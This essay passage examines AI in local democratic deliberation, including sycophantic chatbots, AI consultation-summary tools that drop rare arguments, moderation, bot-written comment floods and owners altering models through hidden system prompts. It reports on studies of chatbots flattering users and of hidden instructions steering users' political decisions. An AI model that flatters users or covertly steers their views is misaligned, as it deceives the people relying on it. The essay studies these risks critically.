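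Sycophantic AI may also affect users outside the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five experiments with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, in which sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships. If talking to neighbours also starts to feel like hard work, fewer residents will want to argue with them in a town hall.

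### Flattering a whole group

The Habermas Machine's reward model predicts what people will endorse, much as the reward models behind flattering chatbots predict what raters will like, so the machine might flatter groups.

Its defenders can fairly reply that a mediator has to please opponents at the same time. A draft that calls the shopkeepers selfish will please the cyclists but lose the shopkeepers' support. The assistant in the example could tell each neighbour a different story only because neither saw the other's screen, but everyone in a mediated group reads the same statement.

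Majority voting weakens this protection. In a group of three cyclists and two shopkeepers, a draft that flatters the cyclists can beat a fair one by three votes to two. The original experiments give some reassurance, because the machine's drafts did not underweight minority opinions on average. For a stronger safeguard, a designer could choose the draft that the least satisfied member is predicted to like best, but that would give a single stubborn resident a lot of power.

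Critics also reply that vague wording can please everyone without deciding anything, as in "The town values both safety and trade." The test by Dong and colleagues makes it unlikely that vagueness is the main reason for the machine's success so far.

But a clear statement can still flatter the whole group. A draft might promise a car-free high street, free parking behind the church and no increase in council tax. Cyclists and shopkeepers might both endorse it, even if the town could not pay for it. Opponents stop a mediator from flattering one side on the questions that divide them, but not from flattering both sides when they want the same thing to be true.

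They also don't protect people outside the group. If all the participants live on or near the high street, none of them will oppose a draft that sends the traffic past the next village. Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem in individual advice, where flattering replies tended to leave out the absent person. A council could check for this by asking who would object to the statement and then showing it to them.

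### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence is best for changes to the model. Some of the 14 models almost never agreed inappropriately, while others did so nearly half the time on the same messages. Sharma and colleagues had shown earlier that the reward model was worth fixing. They instructed a model to flatter, had it write thousands of replies to each misconception, and used different scorers to pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75 per cent of the time, while a perfect judge of truth would have had to do so only about 25 per cent of the time. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input improved its choices.

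A council can test several commercial models before buying one, even though it can't retrain them. It can also keep participants' profiles and past comments out of the conversation, which takes little effort and removes a known source of inappropriate agreement. Fortune (2025) reports similar advice from Cen, who worked on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections. Cen suggested starting with a fairly generic answer and letting the conversation develop from there. Cen also thought some friction could be useful.

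An obvious next step is to tell the assistant to present the strongest opposing case. In the closest test, by Rathje and colleagues, questioning chatbots made people less extreme and less certain. Lower certainty is an improvement only if people were too certain before. Participants also saw the questioning chatbots as highly biased and the validating ones as unbiased, and they preferred talking to the validating ones. A resident who can choose her own assistant may therefore avoid the one that would help her most. The council could reduce this problem by having its assistant give everyone the same cases for and against before asking what they think.

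Labels and changes of tone look much less promising, since neither protected people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

Showing participants one another's words has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the assistant's candour. The cyclist would read the pharmacist's own paragraph about the lorry, and the shopkeeper would read a parent's account of the school crossing. There is little evidence for this approach. Reading one another's opinions did not make people less divided in the Habermas Machine study, but division is the wrong measure here, because two people can face each other's best objections and still disagree. Researchers would need to check whether participants can state the strongest argument against their own view, and whether their opponents would recognise that argument.

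### Objecting for the sake of objecting

Correcting for sycophancy can easily go too far. Cheng and colleagues' comparison model expressed disapproval of whatever the participant had done, which was useful in an experiment but would make it a poor adviser. If an assistant objects to everything, a resident learns as little from its objections as from a flatterer's praise, because it would have objected whether or not she was right. She may also learn to ignore objections in general, including good ones.

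A useful assistant objects more often to unsound claims than to sound ones. The figures below are invented, and the last column shows the difference between the two objection rates.

| Assistant | Objects to unsound claims | Objects to sound claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Contrarian | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Useful critic | 80% | 15% | 65 points |

Most tests of sycophancy measure only part of this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise that strongly challenging a valid claim is a failure, but their main score does not count it, and their test messages include no category for plainly valid claims. The useful critic in the table lets a fifth of unsound claims pass and the contrarian only a twentieth, so a score that ignores challenges to valid claims would rank the contrarian higher. To tell the two apart, a council would have to test the assistant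 on some residents' claims that it knows to be correct, such as the pharmacist's measurement of the back lane, and count how often the assistant disputes them.

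## Whether AI summaries and moderation suppress arguments

A summary that omits an objection hides it from every councillor who votes on the plan, whereas a flattering assistant hides it from one resident. For Habermas, people may treat a result as reasonable only while nobody has found that an argument was suppressed in reaching it. Even a good argument has no force if it never reaches its readers, and this can happen without anyone censoring it. The pharmacist's letter can be stored, tagged and counted in the council's database and still have no chance of changing a councillor's mind if the summary leaves it out.

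Summaries have to leave things out. If forty residents write that the junction by the school is dangerous, one sentence can stand for all forty without weakening their case. But the pharmacist may be the only person who has noticed that the lorry can't turn, so leaving out her comment could lose that argument entirely. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck argues that every act of compression determines what institutions learn.

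Governments in many places already use AI for this compression. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) presents a joint study with the OECD, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*. The study covers 50 cases in 22 countries and identifies nine uses. "Sense-making", or finding patterns in contributions and summarising them, is among the most widespread, along with virtual assistants and translation. The study lists biased data and lack of transparency among the risks. But measuring how often arguments go missing requires comparing a tool's output with what people wrote, and British government teams have published some of the most detailed comparisons.

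### One letter's journey

Suppose the pharmacist writes that her supplier's lorry cannot turn in the back lane, so a closed high street would delay the town's insulin. Her letter goes through six steps:

1. **Collection.** The council's form asks whether she supports the closure and why. If it had asked only about safety and air quality, she would have had nowhere to put her point.
2. **Theme extraction.** A model reads all the letters and proposes a list of recurring themes, one of which is "effects on business".
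3. **Sign-off.** Officials merge, rename or delete themes.
4. **Assignment.** The model tags each letter with themes from the approved list. Hers gets "effects on business".
5. **Summary.** The report states that some businesses were concerned about access.
6. **Reading.** A councillor with ten minutes to spare reads about the five most common themes. Business is sixth.

The details about the lane and the insulin were lost at the second step, when her point became part of a broad theme. Even a councillor who read as far as the sixth theme would learn only what everybody already knew, that some businesses were worried.

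Small losses add up over the six steps. If each step independently preserved an unusual argument 90 per cent of the time, the argument would survive all six only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). In practice, the steps also depend on one another, because a model cannot tag a letter with a theme that is missing from the list. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) cites an earlier test in which language models had to use their own themes, and the best scored only 0.45 out of 1 against human analysts.

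### Reasons recorded as no reason

The UK government's main tool for this work, Consult, follows roughly these steps. DSIT's official record of the tool, *Consult* (2026), describes its output as an initial indication of the themes, on which civil servants base further analysis. It also reports that demand already exceeds capacity and that the government plans a full rollout across departments in 2027.

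The tool's developers first evaluated it on a live consultation when the Scottish Government asked about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. As Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, explain, six officials checked the themes that Consult had given to each response and corrected them where necessary. The team then measured agreement with a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted) and recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool had found):

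F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reviewer thinks a letter contains themes A and C and the tool found only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. Consult's average F1 was 0.76, and the reviewers changed nothing in 60 per cent of responses. Their corrections had little effect on which themes ranked as the most common.

We can learn more about unusual arguments from two special labels. "Other" marked responses with a relevant reason that was not on the list of themes, and "No Reason Given" marked responses with no clear reason.

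| Label | Times Consult used it | Times reviewers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 47 | 793 |
| No Reason Given | 1,086 | 723 |

When reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given" about a third of the time. In these roughly 240 responses, a person apparently gave a reason and the tool recorded none. Some of these corrections may not reflect lost arguments, because reviewers also used "Other" for general negative feeling, and sometimes by mistake. But treating an unfamiliar reason as no reason is a serious problem in a consultation, where unfamiliar reasons may be the most useful contributions.

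The model was only one cause of the omissions. When the reviewers rechecked these responses, they found that Consult's original long list had contained most of the missing themes. The tool then condensed that list, and the officials edited the themes over several tiring rounds. They concluded that they should have trusted the first version more. Keeping the long list available during tagging would be an easy way to preserve some of these arguments.

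### Agreement with a reviewer who has seen the answer

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a later, much larger test, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses on the reform of disability benefits and employment support. Individual reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged 73 per cent of the time (F1 0.816). Two people reviewing the same response chose identical themes only 65 per cent of the time (F1 0.710). The Incubator, the government team that builds Consult, concludes that Consult's themes matched reviewers' choices more closely than reviewers' choices matched each other.

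This comparison favours the tool because the reviewers saw Consult's themes and edited them. Suppose two reviewers independently change 27 per cent of responses each. Each matches Consult's output 73 per cent of the time, but both leave the same response unchanged only 53 per cent of the time (0.73²). Even if they made identical changes to every response they both edited, they would agree with each other less often than either matches Consult. The result is still evidence that many of the edits were matters of judgement, but it doesn't establish that Consult reads letters as well as a person would.

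Reviewers may also accept suggestions too readily. They spent a median of 19 seconds on each response, and noticing a missing theme is harder than accepting a plausible tag. When they made changes, they added themes almost three times as often as they removed them, which suggests that the tool mostly erred by omitting themes.

When the Incubator tested whether Consult changed the ranking of themes, it excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses to a question. This was statistically sensible, because a few extra mentions can move a rare theme far up or down the ranking. But on a question with 5,000 responses, the rule excludes an argument that 249 people made, and it would have excluded the pharmacist's argument too.

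Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5 per cent of responses, which reassured the Incubator that the list covered the common themes. It probably did, but about 3,200 responses still contained something the list did not cover. The rate was almost the same for people with and without a disability, at about 4.4 per cent, so the omissions did not affect disabled people more.

### Whether people would have noticed

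The Department for Transport avoided some of these problems by testing its own tool, CAT, in a blind test where people and the tool analysed the same responses separately. CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people found, or 75 per cent, with rates from 57 to 85 per cent on individual questions. In live consultations, where officials saw the tool's themes before settling on a final list, the figure was 90 per cent. The difference could come partly from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It could also come from better models and different data, because the two tests shared only one consultation.

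About half of the themes that CAT produced in the blind test had no match on the human list. Some may have been trivial or invented, but others may have been real arguments that the human analysts overlooked. The evaluation did not distinguish between these possibilities. A second, imperfect language model decided which themes matched.

Human analysts miss unusual arguments because they usually draw up their themes from a sample of responses. The department's guidance recommends 100 to 200. If the council's analysts read 150 of the 800 letters, they have a 19 per cent chance of seeing the pharmacist's. Even if three people made her argument, the chance of seeing at least one of their letters is only 46 per cent. The analysts may notice the argument later while tagging the rest, but in large consultations they sometimes tag only a sample too. CAT has an advantage over human analysts here because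 it processes every response.

CAT also looks for what the department calls "golden insights", themes that only a few people mention but that could matter a lot for policy. Officials kept most of those it proposed, and by the department's count CAT had found 90 per cent of the final list. But the officials checked for omissions by reading a random sample of responses. If both CAT and the sample missed the pharmacist's letter, officials would not count her argument as a miss. The 90 per cent figure is therefore probably too high for the rarest arguments.

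A better test would start with arguments that the evaluators know are there. They could write twenty unusual but relevant arguments, put each in one or two letters, mix those letters with several hundred real ones, and give the batch to both a model and a team of analysts. Each councillor would read one of the two summaries and try to restate the arguments. If councillors could restate twelve from the model's summary and seven from the analysts', the model would have suppressed fewer arguments but still lost eight. The evaluators could also write some of the arguments in dialect or as angry stories, to see whether those were lost more often.

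Members of the public suspect that AI summaries would suppress arguments. For Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), 144 people discussed Consult in small groups. Two thirds agreed that it would benefit consultations, but many doubted that it could understand sarcasm, regional slang or emotional language. The Department for Transport found no systematic differences in accuracy between the demographic groups it could observe. It also cites Ashwin and colleagues (2025), who found that models' errors in coding interviews were related to who was speaking, though not in a consistent pattern across groups and models.

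### When a reason becomes a topic

Tagging responses by theme can hide the difference between opposing arguments, even when every tag is correct. DSIT's record lists example themes for a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, including "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". One person might write that an advertising ban restricts freedom of choice, and another that advertising aimed at small children undermines it. A tool could correctly give both responses the "freedom of choice" tag and get a perfect F1 score, but the two people would seem to be making the same point to anyone who read only the totals.

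Evaluating a summary as part of an argument requires checking whether it keeps the reasons people gave for their views. Theme scores don't measure this, and neither does the test of minority views in the Habermas Machine experiments.

The summary in Bowling Green, Kentucky, had to cover far more material. Over 33 days in early 2025, 7,890 residents of the surrounding county used Polis to say what they wanted the area to be like in 2050. Polis is an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The residents cast 1,034,868 votes, about 131 each, according to Polygraph's public report, *We Asked. You answered*. Sensemaker, a set of tools from Google's incubator Jigsaw, sorted the statements into topics and used language models to summarise them.

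The highlights in that report include strong support for new arts venues and festivals, and statements in favour of better roads, more cycling infrastructure and possibly a rail service. This list of wishes is useful, but it gives hardly any reasons, and a reader cannot tell whether the people who wanted smoother traffic had an answer for those who wanted the same road for bicycles. Polis contributes to this lack of reasoning because residents vote on statements and do not reply to them.

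Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* describes a report with a short section on the five subtopics with the most statements and a later, fuller section that gives up to five themes for every subtopic. The sections on common ground and disagreement use only statements with at least 20 votes. This prevents agreement between two voters from being presented as a consensus, but it can also exclude a good point submitted too late to get enough votes. A late statement can still influence the list of themes, since the tool uses all the statements for that. Repeated runs put statements in the same topics about 90 per cent of the time, so the same statement might appear under health in one report and under parking in the next.

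According to Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, 90 per cent of the local leaders surveyed said they better understood what the community wanted, and they estimated that the report had saved them 28 days on average. The time saving is plausible and valuable. But leaders who have read only the report cannot know which arguments it left out, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that it left none out.

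English planning authorities found errors in an AI tool's output when they checked it against the public's comments. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes PlanAI, which the University of Liverpool developed with the planning service for Greater Cambridge. In its first trial, PlanAI cut the time needed to summarise three consultations from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Officials in Greenwich, in London, later found that it had attached some comments to the wrong policies, especially where policies overlapped. Some early reports also did not show how many people had raised each issue. The councils came to treat the summaries as first drafts, and some spent two or three weeks preparing data and correcting output.

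An official can correct a wrong tag only if she rereads the comment. If the council has cut the analysis team because the tool takes only sixteen minutes, there may be nobody with time to do that.

### What moderators take out

A bad summary can keep an argument from officials, but moderation can suppress it earlier, while residents are still deliberating. When a moderator removes a comment, other residents lose the chance to answer it or be persuaded by it.

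Moderation can break up an argument even when it keeps every claim. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, describes how a moderator can reject a comment, split it in two and resubmit the parts separately. This makes the votes easier to interpret, since nobody has to accept or reject two ideas at once. But suppose a resident writes, "Close the street, because the new bypass can take the traffic." If a moderator splits this into "Close the street" and "The bypass can take the traffic", people could agree with both without seeing that one is meant to support the other, and someone who knows that the bypass is full loses the best place to challenge that reasoning.

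Rules about tone raise a harder problem. The Nevada Forum's *Digital Moderation Policy*, a typical example from a civic forum, welcomes disagreement but lets the team remove insults, harassment and hostile language at its discretion. Habermas's own conditions provide a good case for such rules, because abuse can also suppress arguments if residents who expect it keep quiet.

An angry comment can contain the best argument in the discussion. Suppose a man writes, "You idiots will kill my mother. The ambulance took nineteen minutes last time, and that was with the street open." A moderator, human or automated, could correctly identify the insult and delete the comment, but that would also remove the information about the ambulance delay. People with the most at stake are likely to be the angriest, so a strict rule against insults may remove the experiences the council most needs to hear about.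 It would be better to hide the first sentence and publish the second, or to ask him to resubmit the comment without the insult.

The City of Mountain View, California, emails people whose comments its moderators remove, telling them which rule they broke and inviting them to revise and resubmit. They can also explain why the comment should stand, but the moderators make the final decision. An automated moderator could send such a message within seconds, while the discussion is still going on.

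### Suggestions that are hard to refuse

A gentler approach is to suggest different wording before anyone posts. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle and colleagues tested this with 1,574 people, who each discussed American gun regulation online with someone who disagreed with them. In some conversations, GPT-3 offered one partner more polite or understanding ways to phrase a message. That person could send a suggestion, edit it or keep the original. The suggestions improved how people rated the conversation but did not change their views on guns.

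This result is encouraging because it suggests that a model can improve the tone without pushing people towards a position. Participants were also free to ignore the model's suggestions. A council's comment form might not be so neutral. If it delayed unrevised comments, placed them lower on the page or marked their writers as uncivil, residents would have to accept the suggestions to be heard. Residents who need the council's goodwill, such as a café owner waiting for a licence, might treat even a harmless suggestion as an instruction.

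Politer wording can also change what a person is claiming. A resident who writes "The council hid the ambulance figures" is accusing officials of insincerity, and they can answer by showing when they published the figures. If a model changes this to "I would appreciate more transparency about ambulances", it removes the accusation they could have answered. In Habermas's account, any participant may challenge another's claim to sincerity, so a rewriting tool should leave such challenges alone unless the author chooses to withdraw them.

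Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, notes that institutions already ignore contributions that break the conventions of formal argument, and suggests that models could turn personal stories into structured arguments that officials will recognise. This could have preserved the old man's point about the bench. A model might have restated it as a need for somewhere older people can wait for the bus, and he could have confirmed that this was what he meant. But making the change without his confirmation would repeat the summary's mistake at an earlier stage. It would also let officials go on reading only one kind of writing.

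Stanford's online platform for Deliberative Polls, which Gelauff and colleagues study, manages a queue of speakers and encourages people who have said little to speak. This helps a shy resident who is waiting for a gap, but for a tenant whose landlord is on the same call, being publicly asked for her opinion might be worse than staying silent. A private message that she could dismiss without anyone else knowing would give her the opportunity to speak without the pressure.

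In the Finnish trial, opinions shifted similarly under human and automated moderation. One kind of moderator could still have kept more arguments out, because a missing argument need not change the average. Researchers could check for this by privately asking all participants afterwards whether they had wanted to make a point but didn't, and what it was.

### A thousand letters from one person

When a summary counts themes, people can also suppress an argument by sending letters about something else. Suppose 40 of the council's 800 letters mention deliveries, and the report leaves out any theme found in fewer than 5 per cent of letters. Deliveries are at exactly 5 per cent, so they are included. Then somebody uses a language model to send 400 letters about parking, each with a different name and story. Deliveries fall to 3.3 per cent and drop out of the report, although nobody has answered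 or deleted any of those 40 letters.

Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, demonstrated in 2019 that such a flood was possible. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* describes how a bot wrote and submitted 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes. The bot's comments made up 55 per cent of the 1,810 the federal government received. Many contained relevant points about costs and coverage. In a survey, people trained to recognise machine-written comments correctly identified Weiss's about half the time, no better than guessing. Language models have improved since then, so a council should not expect its staff to do better today.

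Campaigns organised by people have long sent officials thousands of similar letters. Consult's evaluators separately tested the tool on responses from one campaign website, about disability benefits. Consult's F1 scores against two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, while the reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. In a later round with one reviewer, Consult's score rose to about 0.86. The Incubator finds this encouraging, but the increase may depend as much on how people reviewed the responses as on how well the tool analysed them.

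More than three quarters of the people in Nesta's groups were still concerned about manipulation of the model after they heard what Consult's developers planned to do about it.

The problem arises when officials treat the number of letters as a measure of an argument's strength. Banning AI-written letters would be the wrong response. A resident with poor English may use a chatbot to explain a problem only she knows about, and her argument is as good as it would have been in her own words. For Habermas, it wouldn't matter that a chatbot wrote the letter, as long as she meant what it said and could answer questions about it.

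According to the Department for Transport's own guidance, the share of respondents who mention a theme cannot show how many members of the public agree with it, because people choose whether to respond to a consultation. The guidance also states that a common theme is not necessarily more important for policy than a rare one. But Makinson and colleagues describe the ranking of themes as the key driver of policy recommendations. If that is how officials use the tool, a campaign has a strong incentive to produce more letters and little incentive to improve its arguments.

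A council could survey a random sample of residents to measure support for the closure, and separately compile the arguments that bear on it, listing each one once no matter how many letters contain it. Four hundred letters about parking would then add only as many entries as they contain new points. Someone could still flood the list with invented arguments, so officials would have to check the factual claims, starting with those that would change the decision if true.

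### Finding the way back to the words

Noveck proposes that AI-assisted listening should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, and connect clearly to decisions. Readers should be able to trace its conclusions back to the evidence, and the people it represents should be able to contest them. These last two safeguards are the most useful against suppression because they give other people a chance to find what the tool got wrong.

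Several tools already offer some of this. Sensemaker's sections on agreement and disagreement link to the underlying statements and their votes. CAT keeps an explanation of why it created or merged each theme. Users liked these explanations, although a model can write a convincing one for a bad merger. The Computational Democracy Project recommends that organisers publish all the comments when a Polis conversation ends, and the data show which ones the moderators rejected.

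Links from a summary to its sources work well for exposing invented or distorted claims, but much less well for exposing omissions, because a missing argument has no sentence in the summary to link from. The pharmacist also needs links in the other direction, from her letter to the themes it was assigned and the lines of the summary that rely on it. If the only line is "some businesses were concerned about access", she can see at once that the summary doesn't mention the lane.

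According to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a tool in Greater Cambridge summarises people's comments as they submit them. They can amend the summary before it goes to the councils, which lets them restore anything it left out. People can also refuse AI summarising, as about 5 per cent did in a recent consultation, and officials then read their responses in the traditional way. MHCLG reports that planners thought this struck the right balance.

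Even if residents approve the summaries of their own comments, the tool can still lose their arguments when it combines those summaries with hundreds of others. People also tend to accept what they are shown, and hardly any of *Habermolt*'s users corrected their agents. The council should therefore ask residents again once the draft report exists, with a specific question such as "Does this report contain your main reason?" If 5 per cent of 800 residents answer no, officials would have 40 comments to reread, which would take an afternoon. At the same rate, a consultation with 100,000 responses would leave 5,000 to reread, and the council would need to group the complaints before answering them.

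Dembrane, a Dutch start-up, brings this check into the meeting. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to…?* (2026) describes people talking in small groups while their phones record them. The software transcribes the conversations and identifies themes while everyone is still there, so that they can challenge its interpretation together. The company counts almost 3,000 projects in two years, but that figure doesn't measure how many errors participants catch.

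If participants check the summary together rather than alone, one may notice that it has dropped another's point. But checking as a group also brings back the social pressures of a meeting. A tenant, for example, may not want to tell the group that the missing argument about rents was hers, so participants also need a private way to object. And as Consultation Guru points out, analysing an unrepresentative group's views more accurately doesn't make the group representative.

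A right to contest also needs a consequence. If an official can answer the pharmacist's objection by saying that the report is final, she learns that her argument was left out but can't get it restored. The council could attach every contested passage to the report in the resident's own words, and require the officials who recommend a closure to answer each distinct argument there. They might answer hers by measuring the lane, or by letting lorries in before ten. If a campaign sent hundreds of objections making the same argument at this stage too, the officials would have to answer it only once.

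## Whether control of the tool is a form of coercion

The council can stop letting the pharmacist contest its report. It also chose the consultation question, wrote the model's instructions and decided what would count as success, and the company that supplies the model can change the model overnight. Even if neither ever misuses this power, the residents still have to argue inside a process that other people control.

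Each of these choices can bias a discussion without anyone lying. Asking "How should we close the high street?" leaves out residents who want it open. An instruction to keep conversations constructive may lead the chatbot to move on too quickly from someone who thinks the plan is unjust. If the council measures success by satisfaction, it will probably keep whichever version of the chatbot flatters people most.

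The wording of a question also changes what a model writes. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, varying the contested terms and political premises in the questions. These changes shifted the political stance of the answers across the models. A council that asks for a briefing on "ending the war on motorists" will probably get a different briefing than one that asks about "safer streets", even if both use the same model.

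### A switch that nobody uses

Suppose a clerk at a residents' meeting can cut the microphones but never does, so every resident speaks and every argument is heard. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) would say that the residents are still unfree in one respect. They distinguish interference, which is an act, from domination, which is an unchecked power to interfere, whether or not anyone uses it.

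The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom were only the absence of interference, these slaves would be fairly free, and one who learned to keep his master in a good mood would become freer still. Republicans such as the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit reject that conclusion and hold that freedom requires non-domination, meaning that nobody has a master's power over you.

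Habermas's wording supports both answers. His 1998 list requires communication to be free from coercion, and an unused switch coerces nobody. But in 1981 he wrote that people who argue must presuppose that the structure of their communication excludes force. A hall with a secret switch does not exclude force, even if the clerk never uses the switch.

The narrower reading fits the rest of Habermas's theory better. He applies the demand to the process of argument, not to background relations such as a tenant's lease. If every unchecked power in the background violated the demand, no town with landlords and employers could come close to meeting it. The non-coercion presupposition therefore covers interference, even when nobody notices it, and the fear of interference, but not a power that alters nobody's words or judgement. Fear counts because a café owner who softens her objection in case officials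 read the chat logs has already changed what the others hear.

Domination still matters because it affects what people are entitled to believe about their discussion. They are entitled to treat a result as reasonable only while scrutiny reveals no suppressed argument. In the town hall, the residents take any cut for an equipment fault, so they cannot tell an honest clerk with a switch from a dishonest one. Even if their discussion was free, they have no good grounds for thinking so.

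The distinction between non-domination and secure non-interference makes a practical difference here, though some critics say the first is just a more obscure name for the second. A council that worries only about interference will look for a trustworthy supplier, while one that worries about domination will limit what any supplier, or any later council, can do.

### When money and office replace talk

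According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry by Finlayson and Rees, Habermas thinks modern societies hold together in two ways. In the lifeworld, which includes families, neighbourhoods and civic groups, people coordinate mainly by talking and giving reasons. In markets and bureaucracies, money and administrative power do much of the coordinating instead. A shopper can buy a loaf without convincing the baker that she deserves it, and a driver has to pay a parking fine even if he thinks the rule is silly.

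Habermas accepts this as a relief, because nobody has time to negotiate every purchase. The harm comes when money and power take over matters that people can settle only by reaching an understanding. He calls this the colonisation of the lifeworld. Finlayson and Rees give the example of housing and healthcare. Once people see these as mere commodities, landlords can evict tenants and hospital staff can turn away patients without moral qualms.

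Software that forwards letters about drains to the drains department does no such harm. The consultation would be closer to colonisation if the council bought the lowest-priced tool that could clear eight hundred letters by Friday, because price and speed would then determine how much argument took place. The pharmacist would go unheard because of a procurement target, even though nobody had threatened her or decided to ignore her.

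The theory is less useful for deciding whether control of a particular tool is coercive. Habermas tends to treat markets and offices as places where people only pursue advantage, but the German theorists Axel Honneth and Hans Joas object that people there do many other things, including reason with one another. An engineer at Google, for example, can care about fair argument, so a company's ownership of an AI mediator is a reason to look for commercial interests in the design, not proof of them.

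### Whose words people think in

Monti argues that control over language models threatens something more basic than any single consultation, namely how people work out what they need. On Habermas's account, they do this partly by talking, using value-laden words that others can criticise. Monti adds the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of strong evaluation, in which people step back from a desire and ask whether it is admirable or shameful, and they need a vocabulary to do so. A man who wants to drive to the bakery might think of this as independence, laziness or "car dependency", and the word he uses may change what he wants for the street.

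Chatbots now supply such words in a vast number of conversations. Their developers can influence which words they supply through training data, filters and instructions, and a user cannot change the developers' minds by arguing with the chatbot. Monti compares the danger to what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. Someone with rich or half-formed values enters an institution that offers a simplified version of them, and the simplified version takes over. For example, someone who started walking for fresh air ends up chasing a step count. Monti thinks a chatbot could do this more subtly, because it can adapt its wording to each person and does not need a crude score.

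Monti calls the result linguistic domination, following Pettit's definition of domination as a capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's choices. Large companies and governments could "colonize the commons of discourse", bending shared words towards ends that nobody else has approved. His clearest example is a filter on certain political opinions, since the people it affects have no say in it.

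Such a filter would be actual interference, so it would violate Habermas's presupposition as soon as it blocked a relevant argument. The argument about vocabulary is more speculative. Monti offers no measurements showing that chatbots have narrowed a community's moral language. He also describes their current use of value words as erratic, which would make it hard to push a whole town in one direction, though a fixed instruction from the owner could make it much steadier. Newspapers and planners have always spread their own vocabulary too. But readers can usually tell where a newspaper stands, and neighbours can discuss the same front page, whereas each resident talks to the chatbot alone.

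A council could test whether its chatbot changes what residents say by asking them to describe the street in their own words before and after they use it. If a resident first mentions "the bench where we waited" and later calls it "public seating provision", the tool has affected the content of the description as well as its style.

### Owners who change a model's politics

The simplest way for an owner to change a model's leanings is to edit its system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation and that users normally cannot see. An owner can attempt this without retraining the model. In one experiment, *Political Plasticity* (2026) used a two-sentence system prompt that told the model to answer as a political consultant with a given ideology.

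One such change reached the public in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Users noticed because the replies were out of place. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to notice.

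Hidden instructions can also change what users decide. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans form opinions on little-known policies and divide a city budget with help from a chatbot. Some used a chatbot with hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative, and others used one without such instructions. Members of both parties who used a biased chatbot tended to move towards its leaning. Together with the experiments on persuasion and biased autocomplete, this is good evidence that the owner's power is real.

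An owner can also change a model's politics by accident. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models a standard political questionnaire in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of each statement, and found that larger models consistently gave more libertarian-left answers. If a council accepts its supplier's upgrade to a larger model halfway through a consultation, later residents might get a chatbot with different political leanings.

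### A neutral facilitator that moved the money

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a facilitator with no political instructions can affect what a group decides. In the main experiment, 675 people in groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities, and their answers helped determine a real donation. Each group held three five-minute discussions: one without a facilitator, one with a model that mainly summarised, and one with a model that looked for problems such as premature agreement.

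Neither model significantly increased consensus. But compared with unassisted discussions, participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less after talking with the problem-spotting model and 3.8 points less after talking with the summarising one. On a street budget of £200,000, a shift of 5.5 points would move £11,000. In the transcripts, the models often repeated splits that participants had proposed, which may explain the shift because it could turn one person's unusual suggestion into everyone else's starting point.

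The team had not planned this analysis. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 differences to examine, so some could have appeared by chance, although chance would rarely produce one as clear as the largest. The study also had no human facilitator for comparison, and a human might have repeated the same proposals.

Participants preferred having a facilitator and reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the money moved. Many also said the models made sure everyone was heard, but the differences in how often members spoke hardly changed. A council that asked residents whether the process felt fair would not have found out about the £11,000.

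Nobody operating the tool was trying to steer the discussion, so this was not strategic action. It may still have violated Habermas's non-coercion presupposition, because a number gained influence through repetition rather than through any reason in its favour.

### Panels, avatars and participatory washing

Critics of citizens' panels think an organiser can control the result long before anyone opens a chat window. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) describe the European Citizens' Panels, in which the European Commission brings together citizens from across the EU to make recommendations. They observed and assisted at the 2023 panel on virtual worlds.

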